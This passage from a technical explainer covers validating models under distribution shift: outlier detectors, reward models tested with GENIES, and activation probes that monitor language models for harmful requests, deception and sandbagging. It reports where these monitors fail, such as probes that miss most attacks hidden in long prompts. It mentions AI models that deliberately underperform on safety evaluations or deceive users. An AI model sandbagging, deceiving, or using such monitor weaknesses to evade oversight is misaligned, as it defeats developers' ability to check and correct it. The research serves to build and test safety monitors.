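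The amylase result was more misleading. P had a lower error than validation in all 20 replications, with a difference of 1.39, but it had mostly chosen networks in which almost every hidden unit was inactive and which gave nearly the same prediction for every variant. Such networks have a very low P. They also had a low error, because on this task predicting the training average for every variant gave a lower error than almost any real attempt at prediction. A protein engineer couldn't use these networks, since they don't show which variants are better.

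When Nagarsekar and colleagues removed the collapsed networks, those with mostly inactive units, the advantage shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. The rank transfer of 0.01 is for the remaining networks. For all 48 it was −0.75, because the collapsed networks did badly in validation and well in deployment. Anyone who selects by flatness or simplicity should check that the chosen model's predictions vary.

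### What the inputs cannot show

Distance matching, weighting and adversarial validation all use deployment inputs without their labels, so they cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a laboratory replaces its assay with one in which molecules must pass through a cell wall before they can bind to the target. The list of molecules stays the same, and so does every distance, weight and classifier score. But large molecules that bound well in the old assay may now fail, and a model that used size correctly for the old assay may become the worst candidate.

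A map can go out of date in the same way. If a power station closes, the locations and their distances to the monitoring stations don't change, but pollution near the plant does. Matching the split more carefully would only reproduce the old situation more exactly. Developers who suspect such a change need new measurements, or older data in which a similar change took place. For molecules, this could be results from several assays. In DrugOOD, validation on held-out assays predicted the AUC on further new assays to within two points, while ordinary validation was 18 points too high.

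## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs: tuning on stand-in outliers

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will give one of those ten labels to anything, including an X-ray or a page of text. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) compares this to a phone assistant that recognizes only English and turns any other language into an unrelated English sentence. Developers can add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, so the software can withhold an answer. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and call the unfamiliar inputs outliers.

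A detector only has to flag an outlier, not label it correctly. But most detectors have settings, which developers usually tune on stand-in outliers.

### How ODIN works

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN detects unfamiliar images using an existing classifier, without retraining it. An earlier method scored each image by the classifier's highest class probability, because classifiers tend to be more confident about familiar images. ODIN changes that score in two ways and then applies a threshold.

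The first change is a temperature, T. If f_i is the classifier's raw output for class i, the probability of that class becomes

p_i = exp(f_i / T) / Σ exp(f_j / T),

where the sum runs over all classes. An ordinary classifier has T = 1. Take a classifier with three classes (dog, cat and truck), a photograph of a dog and an outlier:

| Image | Raw outputs | Score, T = 1 | Score, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
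| Dog | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Outlier | 4, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

At T = 1 the outlier gets a higher familiarity score than the dog, because dogs resemble cats and the close second-largest output lowers the dog's score. Raising the temperature lowers both scores, but only their order matters. At a high temperature, the score depends mainly on the average gap between the largest output and the others, which is 5.5 for the dog and 3 for the outlier, so the dog scores higher.

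The second change is a small perturbation of the image. ODIN moves every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score S:

new image = x + ε × sign(∇ log S(x)).

This raises log S by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The slopes tend to be steeper for familiar images, so their scores rise more, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores.

ODIN then flags every image that scores at or below a threshold, set so that 95% of familiar images pass. Developers can set this threshold without outliers, but they still have to choose T and ε.

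On one network trained on CIFAR-10, the older method missed 34.7% of outliers cropped from Tiny ImageNet (a collection of small photographs in 200 classes), while ODIN missed 4.3%.

### Settings chosen with the test outliers

Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination that missed the fewest of them, and tested on the rest. Although no image was used for both tuning and testing, the two sets of outliers came from the same dataset, so this is oracle selection and the 4.3% is a target-selected result.

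They checked how much the choice of tuning data mattered by tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on the others. With the same network, six of the seven tuning datasets, including two of pure noise, gave identical results. The seventh, cropped pictures of scenes, led to ε = 0, which raised the share of missed outliers from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized Tiny ImageNet images and from 4.8% to 10.4% on resized scenes. ODIN still missed far fewer than the older method, which missed 40.7% and 33.6%.

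Liang and colleagues conclude that the choice of tuning outliers appears not to matter. That is reasonable for deciding whether to use ODIN at all, but less reasonable if a doubled miss rate matters. They also ran this check only for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1,000 for every outlier dataset of photographs but 1 for both kinds of noise, so noise might have been a worse stand-in for CIFAR-100 classifiers.

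Most of these outliers were also fairly easy to detect. In a harder test, Liang and colleagues trained the network on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as outliers. Even with settings chosen for those 20 classes, ODIN missed 81.1% of the outliers, compared with 84.1% for the older method.

### Three datasets instead of two

Shafaei and colleagues proposed an evaluation in which the tuning outliers and the test outliers come from different datasets:

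1. Train on a source dataset, such as pictures of clothing.
2. Choose the detector's settings, including its threshold, by how well it separates held-out clothing from a second dataset, such as handwritten digits.
3. Measure its accuracy on new pictures of clothing mixed with a third dataset, such as colour photographs.

The study covered every compatible combination of seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. This gave 308 triplets per method, compared with 46 pairs in the usual two-dataset evaluation, and more than 10,000 experiments in all. Half the test images were outliers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

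Accuracy fell most for a plain classifier trained to separate the source images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets but averaged 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset evaluation overestimated its accuracy. ODIN did best on the datasets with larger images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%.

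Choosing the more accurate image classifier didn't help either. ODIN and the simple probability threshold both detected outliers better with VGG, an older network design, than with the more accurate ResNet.

Part of the drop may come from the thresholds. Digits are so easy to tell from clothing that many thresholds separate them perfectly, and the chosen one may be far too lenient for harder outliers. A detector with a poor threshold could still rank outliers correctly, as some detectors of generated images did. The averages also include mismatches that a sensible developer would avoid, such as tuning on noise to prepare for photographs. Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the most varied outliers available.

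### Training on a broad set of outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took variety further in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). They showed the classifier a large, mixed collection of outliers during training and taught it to be unsure about them. With K classes, the quantity to minimize is

classification loss on familiar images + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ log p_k,

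where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when an outlier gets the same probability, 1/K, for every class. The hope is that a classifier that has learned to be unsure about thousands of kinds of image will also be unsure about new ones.

The choice of collection therefore matters. Many researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its creators later withdrew over ethical concerns. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reports that detectors trained on other datasets did not match the originals. Some later work, such as *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), uses a cleaned subset of 300,000 images from Tiny Images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the advantage of outlier exposure faded as the benchmark grew.

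### Tuning without real outliers

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for outliers for tuning. During training, the network learns to set a temperature for each image. Developers then choose the ε that most raises the scores of familiar validation images. Like ODIN, this method relies on the perturbation raising the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers, but it also assumes that the best ε for familiar images separates them well from outliers.

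Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, compared three stand-ins for real outliers, for use with detectors that still need tuning. The first two are images of random noise and familiar images with a faint perturbation designed to confuse the classifier. The third, their own method, treats some known classes as unfamiliar. They remove a random set of classes, retrain the network on the rest and tune the detector to flag the removed ones. They repeat this with different sets, choose the settings that work best on average and apply them to the original network. For CIFAR-100, this requires training 80 extra networks.

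These are the averages of their published AUCs over six outlier datasets for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet, in percent.

| Detector | Settings | CIFAR-100: noise | Perturbed | Held-out classes | ImageNet: noise | Perturbed | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| KNN | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
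| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

Held-out classes were the best stand-in for VRA and PLF, the two detectors with several settings. For the others, no stand-in was consistently best. Noise was the riskiest choice. VRA and PLF lost more than ten points on CIFAR-100 when tuned on it, probably because a detector with several settings can adapt to noise in ways that don't help with photographs. KNN also lost 11 points on ImageNet when tuned on noise, although it has only one setting. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest training images, and the setting is how many of these neighbours to use.

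### How OpenOOD separates its outliers

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023; not the Zhang group that trained detectors on image patches) built a common benchmark with fixed validation outliers. They criticize earlier work for using test samples to choose settings, and name ODIN and Generalized ODIN as examples, although Generalized ODIN was designed to avoid this.

| Familiar data | Validation outliers | Near test outliers | Far test outliers |
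|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | The other CIFAR dataset, the rest of Tiny ImageNet | Digits (two datasets), textures, places |
| ImageNet | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, the rest of OpenImage-O |

OpenImage-O is a varied collection of photographs, iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The validation outliers share no classes with the test outliers, and neither do the separate outliers that the benchmark provides for methods such as outlier exposure. In the benchmark's first version, the outliers for these methods shared some classes with the test outliers, so a detector could learn those classes in advance.

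Near outliers are meant to be harder to detect than far ones. In the first *OpenOOD* (2022), near outliers differed from the familiar data only in their classes, while far outliers also came from a visibly different domain. Zhang and colleagues still group the CIFAR outliers by content, but because ImageNet has so many classes, they group its outliers by how well existing detectors identify them.

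Validation outliers can resemble test outliers even when the two sets share no classes. They come from the same collections as some of the test outliers, so they may share image sizes, sources and processing. They are much closer to the test outliers than a developer's stand-ins are likely to be to the outliers that appear in use.

Not all papers keep validation outliers separate from test outliers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does, using validation outliers that share no classes with the test data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) warns that conclusions can depend heavily on a detector's settings, but for each kind of outlier it reports the setting that scored best on that same kind.

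### Whether the tuned settings carry over

Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different OpenOOD datasets in turn. Changing the tuning dataset changed the share of outliers missed enough to alter which detector ranked first.

They also compared their held-out classes with OpenOOD's validation outliers. On ImageNet, held-out classes gave slightly better results on near outliers for four of the five detectors, but worse results on far outliers for all five. The largest losses were 3.4 points for PLF and 3.0 for VRA. This makes sense because a held-out class resembles a near outlier, while OpenOOD's validation images come from one of the far test datasets. Each stand-in worked better for the outliers it resembled, so we can't tell from this comparison which would do better on a new kind of outlier.

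Lee and Kang measured carry-over more directly. For each outlier dataset, they fitted a detector once on half of that dataset and once on the other outlier datasets, then tested both versions on the remaining half. They did this for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. These are the average AUCs, in percent:

| What the developers fit | ImageNet, same outliers | ImageNet, other outliers | CIFAR-100, same outliers | CIFAR-100, other outliers |
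|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

Someone choosing among these four by the "same outliers" score would pick the last one on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet that would be the right choice, although the score would be seven points too high. On CIFAR-100 it would be the worst, with a regret of 6.1 points compared with fitting nothing. The gap between the "same outliers" result and the result on unseen outliers is even larger at a working threshold. With 95% of familiar images accepted, the last detector appeared to miss 5% of outliers on ImageNet but missed 35% of those from a dataset it hadn't seen.

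Lee and Kang also tuned the single constant on the dataset from which OpenOOD takes its validation outliers. The results were 89.4% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, the same as when they tuned it on the other test datasets. They conclude that choosing one number this way is sound. It is safe, but it gained only 0.3 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-100 over the score that needs no fitting. Tuning separately on each test dataset would have gained 0.8 and 1.4 points. The validation dataset is one of the test datasets, which slightly favours the result.

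This doesn't contradict the results of Mondal and colleagues, who tested different detectors, some with several settings. They also measured how many outliers the detectors missed, which can change a lot even when the AUC changes little.

### Learning the dataset instead of the unfamiliar

The problem depends more on whether the detector's inputs reveal which known class an image resembles than on the number of fitted values. A network with about 140,000 parameters that used only the 13 summary measures lost 3.5 points on ImageNet when the outliers changed, half as much as the detector with one weight per feature. Suppose the tuning outliers are textures and many of them look like honeycomb, one of ImageNet's classes. A detector that has class information can then learn to flag anything that resembles honeycomb, which works on other textures but not on unfamiliar animals.

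Lee and Kang tested this with two detectors that used the distances from an image to every class. One received the distances in class order, and the other received them sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. When the outliers were changed, the first detector lost 8.3 points on ImageNet and the second lost 3.1. On CIFAR-100, they lost 16.8 and 6.8 points.

They also derived a formula for detectors that add up weighted features. A detector's separation is the distance between the average scores of familiar images and outliers, in standard deviations. When the tuning outliers come from other datasets, the separation lost is

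length × (1 − cos θ),

where the length is how far the test outliers lie from the familiar images in the detector's features, and θ is the angle between that direction and the average direction of the tuning outliers. If the length is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the loss is 0.2. If the cosine is 0.4, it is 1.2. These cosines are close to the averages Lee and Kang measured for detectors that couldn't and could identify the class. Across 274 combinations of detector inputs and networks, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

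The formula shows why a stand-in at the right distance can still be a poor one. Distance matching for molecules has the same weakness. Developers can't calculate the angle for outliers they have never seen, but they can treat each of their outlier datasets in turn as the unknown one and compare its direction with those of the others. If the datasets point in different directions, a detector fitted closely to them will probably do much worse on a new kind of outlier.

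## Classifiers that oversee language models: testing on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can easily check an outlier detector's answers when the task is to tell handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. It is much harder to check whether a language model's research plan is sound, or whether the model is deceiving its user, but developers use classifiers for these judgements too. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how well they follow the instruction, and developers use the scores to train or monitor the language model. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A probe might flag a dangerous request or a dishonest answer.

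Developers train both kinds of classifier on cases where labels are easy to get, such as simple questions or invented conversations. They need the classifiers most where labels are scarce, so they have to choose among candidate classifiers by how well each performs on a proxy for the real shift.

### How GENIES imitates the jump to uncheckable tasks

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduces pairs of tasks for testing reward models on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers train a reward model on one task, the source, and test it on the other, the target. People can check the answers to both, but the training method is not allowed to use the target labels. Researchers hope that a method that carries over from easy maths to hard maths will also carry over to questions nobody can check. Clymer and colleagues compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

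They made 69 pairs of eight kinds. These are examples of each:

| Kind of shift | Source task | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Difficulty | Easy visual puzzles | Hard visual puzzles |
| Quality | Telling poor answers from worse ones | Telling good answers from better ones |
| Similarity to internet text | Ordinary Python | Python with altered rules |
| Encoding | English instructions | Spanish instructions |
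| Context | Maths questions | Fiction about someone good at maths |
| Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | The better answer is shorter | The better answer is longer |

Clymer and colleagues call the last two kinds "probing" shifts because each pair tests for a particular mistake. They call the other six "extreme" shifts, which are simply large changes.

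They mostly used LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, and trained it with LoRA, the method of small additions that Kutlusan and Li used on medical images. The model did well on the extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, it picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions, where guessing would give 50%. But after the same kind of training, it scored only 42% when the instructions asked for a wrong answer, because it still favoured the correct one. A developer who validated on US history would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

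The trained model had apparently learned something closer to "prefer responses that resemble ordinary internet text". Clymer and colleagues compared it with an untrained LLaMA-30B baseline, which picks the response to which it assigns the higher average probability. The trained model agreed with this baseline on 70% of the target examples but chose the correct answer on only 66%. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

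### Which tuning methods carried over

For their benchmark, Clymer and colleagues kept 15 varied pairs on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. They score a method by its differential elicitation,

DE = (S − Z) / T,

where S is its accuracy on the target task after training on the source, Z is the baseline's accuracy and T is the accuracy of a model trained on the target task itself. If S is 70%, Z is 50% and T is 80%, the score is 25%. Unlike the gap closed, it can't normally reach 100%. Matching T on all 15 pairs would give about 48%.

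Besides LoRA, they tried learning an artificial prompt (prompt-tuning) and putting five solved examples in the prompt (few-shot). The other methods find a direction in the model's activations. Mass Mean Shift subtracts the average activations for bad responses from those for good ones, then picks whichever response lies further along the resulting direction. LAT does much the same with activations from a different part of the network. CRA and CCS ask the model whether a response follows the instruction and find a direction that separates true answers from false ones. CCS does this without labels. All figures are percentages. The accuracy column was measured on familiar data, and the other columns are DE scores.

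| Method | In-distribution accuracy | 15 benchmark pairs | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86 | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| LAT, prompt 1 | 84 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| CRA | 85 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| LAT, prompt 2 | 80 | 4 | −3 | 11 |
| CCS | 53 | 4 | −20 | 16 |
| LoRA | 94 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Few-shot | 61 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt-tuning | 84 | −1 | −6 | 9 |
| Random guessing | 50 | −1 | −24 | 8 |

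Choosing the method with the highest in-distribution accuracy would mean choosing LoRA, which scores 8 points below Mass Mean Shift on the benchmark. But in-distribution accuracy ranked Mass Mean Shift, CRA and the two versions of LAT in nearly the right order, so it seems more useful for comparing similar methods than different ones.

The extreme shifts were a poor proxy for the probing shifts. Across the eight trained entries, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.2. CCS scored worst on the extreme shifts and best on the probing shifts. Its high probing score is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing scores 8% there, only a point below LoRA. The baseline does worse than chance on those tasks, so a method can gain just by failing to learn the misleading rule, as was also the case with Colored MNIST.

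Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA also depends heavily on one pair. It beat LoRA on only seven of the 15 pairs, and nearly two thirds of its total lead comes from the pair in which short answers are better in training and long answers are better in testing. On that pair, Mass Mean Shift scored 63%, LoRA scored 0% and guessing scored 52%. A developer who validated on a single pair could easily have chosen either method.

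### What would make the analogy a good one

A target task is useful only if the model could do it with the right training. Otherwise, a low score may only show that the model lacks a needed ability, such as knowing Spanish. Clymer and colleagues checked this with T, which was close to 100% on most of the targets.

The desired rule and the likely wrong rules should also give the same answers on the source task and different answers on the target task. US history doesn't meet this requirement as a target task, because a model can do well on it either by judging whether answers follow the instruction or by preferring plausible text. The probing shifts meet it, but only for mistakes that someone anticipated.

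The hardest requirement is that the validation tasks make the rules disagree in the same way as they will in deployment. A reward model could do well on every GENIES task by predicting what a human judge would say. On a task too hard for human judges, following that rule would lead it to reward persuasive mistakes, and no task that people can check will reveal the problem. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding tasks on which language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text.

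Even good average performance on the target tasks may not be enough. If developers use the reward model to train another model, that training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the reward model's worst-case performance matters more than its average.

Including even a few examples from the target task in the training data can also invalidate the test. On most of the pairs checked, replacing about six of 650 training examples with target examples completely changed the result. One exception was the preference for short answers, which persisted even when a tenth of the training examples contradicted it. A developer who can verify even a few difficult cases may therefore gain a lot by training on them, but would then need to test on a different shift.

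### Easy-to-hard research since GENIES

The ranking of methods on LLaMA-30B is now out of date, but researchers have continued to use easy tasks as stand-ins for hard ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained only on easy chess puzzles did well on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones. The difficulty ratings came from human play, and puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for a model.

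*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported more encouraging results. Training on easy questions recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones gave over an unsupervised baseline, although this share may fall when the gap in difficulty is large enough. Which questions counted as hardest also depended on how difficulty was measured, so two developers could build quite different easy-to-hard splits from the same data.

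*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) argues that such tests may have given overly optimistic results because their datasets were too clean. The researchers built datasets with a prominent feature unrelated to truth, with unbalanced training examples, or with questions that have no verifiable answer. The prominent feature hurt the performance of every prompting and probing method they studied. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't solve the problem.

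### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o and applied the probes to activations from Llama-3.3-70B. For development, they used four outside datasets, including medical records and conversations with harmful requests. They tested the probes on new examples from those four datasets and on two datasets they had not used in development, one of posts about mental health and one of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

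The six probe designs in the comparison differ in how they combine information from the words of a conversation. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each word, had the highest average AUC on the development data, above 95%. The softmax probe, which weights words by their own scores, was slightly better on the test data. Choosing by development AUC would therefore have missed the best design, but the regret was small because the two were nearly tied.

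On the four familiar sources, the probes performed about as well as language models that McKenzie and colleagues had prompted or fine-tuned for the same job. The probes' results on the two new sources were less predictable. They beat all of these models except Llama-3.3-70B on the harmful requests. They lost to almost all of them on the mental-health posts, and the researchers don't know why.

McKenzie and colleagues raised the AUC of one fine-tuned model, Gemma-3-12B, from below 70% to about 90% on one development dataset by changing how many batches of examples it processed before each update. It then did about as well as a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the familiar sources, but worse on both new ones. They suspect that they hadn't tuned it enough. It may also have been tuned too closely to the development sources.

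GPT-4o wrote the training texts and labelled all the data, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. People who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. But the researchers removed ambiguous conversations, which real users will still produce.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, but validated them only on short prompts. None of the harmless validation prompts involved coding, but all of the harmless short test prompts did. The test data also included very long prompts, some containing entire software projects, and attacks disguised to avoid detection.

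They set each probe's operating threshold on the validation data, with false alarms on ordinary requests weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. These are error rates on part of the test data, in percent:

| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the text | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
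| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |

On short prompts alone, the attention probe looks slightly better than the rolling probe under these weights. On long prompts it misses almost nine attacks in ten, probably because the harmless text outweighs the few harmful words. MultiMax has the opposite problem and flags too many harmless long prompts. It adds up the highest scores in the text, and a longer text has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low. The rolling probe uses the highest average score in any window of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which limits both problems.

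Kramár and colleagues adopted the rolling probe for further experiments after comparing test errors, so its overall score partly reflects selection on the test data. But they used validation data to choose among 100 random seeds for each design. This choice lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 points on average, but by a median of only 0.3, compared with using the seed that had the median validation loss. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one. Choosing the best design instead of the linear probe lowered the error by 3.9 points.

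They also used an automated search to try about 2,500 designs. The resulting probes improved less on the test data than expected from their validation scores, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to lucky random seeds.

Training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones, which is a good reason to leave them out of training. Validation takes less compute because it requires no repeated training passes. Developers who know that users will send long prompts could include some in validation and keep other distribution shifts for the final test.

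### Deception learned from role-play

Deception is harder to validate on because developers have to stage the examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, including role-play in which a model acts out honest and dishonest characters. They tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUC was between 96% and 99.9%, but the researchers still consider the probes insufficient as a robust defence.

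Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found much weaker transfer with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging and on two sets of responses about insider trading. These are the AUCs, in percent:

| Test data | Ordinary probe | Features chosen by a language model | Features chosen with test labels |
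|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 70.6 | 88.1 | 92.9 |
| Sandbagging | 60.6 | 66.2 | 83.2 |

The last column shows the results of a form of oracle selection. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to 100 combined features, then used labelled test scenarios to find the 8 to 15 features on which a probe trained on role-play transferred best. The role-play data therefore contained the information needed for the probe to transfer, but ordinary training gave too much weight to other features.

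They had no development data for the new scenarios, so they used a language model to select the features. They showed it the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values of each feature, and it described the difference between them and rated how well that difference would generalize. A probe using the 19 top-rated features closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging.

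On the other insider-trading set, where the model has to confirm or deny what it did, the ordinary probe already reached 87.4%. Selecting the highest-variance features worked about as well on this set as selecting features with test labels, but far worse on the reports and on sandbagging. A developer who validated on this set would have had no reason to prefer the better method.

Yoo and Skapars also took their activations from a layer that had transferred best between domains in earlier research. If that research used the same scenarios, their choice of layer already relied on some information from the test.

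### When nobody can check the proxy

When a model is told to play a liar, a probe may learn to detect acting or the wording of the instruction instead of deception. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares several sources of examples, including natural responses, responses from a model told to behave in a certain way, and responses from a model given only an incentive to do so. Probes for behaviour that is visible in the text carried over well between sources, but probes for behaviour that depends on intent, such as deception and sandbagging, were much more sensitive to the change. The paper proposes testing on incentivized responses to predict failures in real monitoring. These are probably a better proxy than more role-play because nobody has told the model to deceive.

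Someone still has to label those responses. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement might be a lie or a mistake, and the text alone may not show which. They consider several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

Waiting to label deployment data doesn't solve this either. A hundred labels removed most of the regret for camera traps, but every photograph there could help compare the models. If one conversation in 100,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none. Reviewing only the conversations a probe flags would reveal its false alarms but not the cases it missed.

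As with image detectors, developers can at least use ordinary inputs to set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs to allow 1% false alarms on unrelated chats, and their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their test scenarios. Developers can recheck the false-alarm rate on real traffic, but the detection rate still comes from staged examples.
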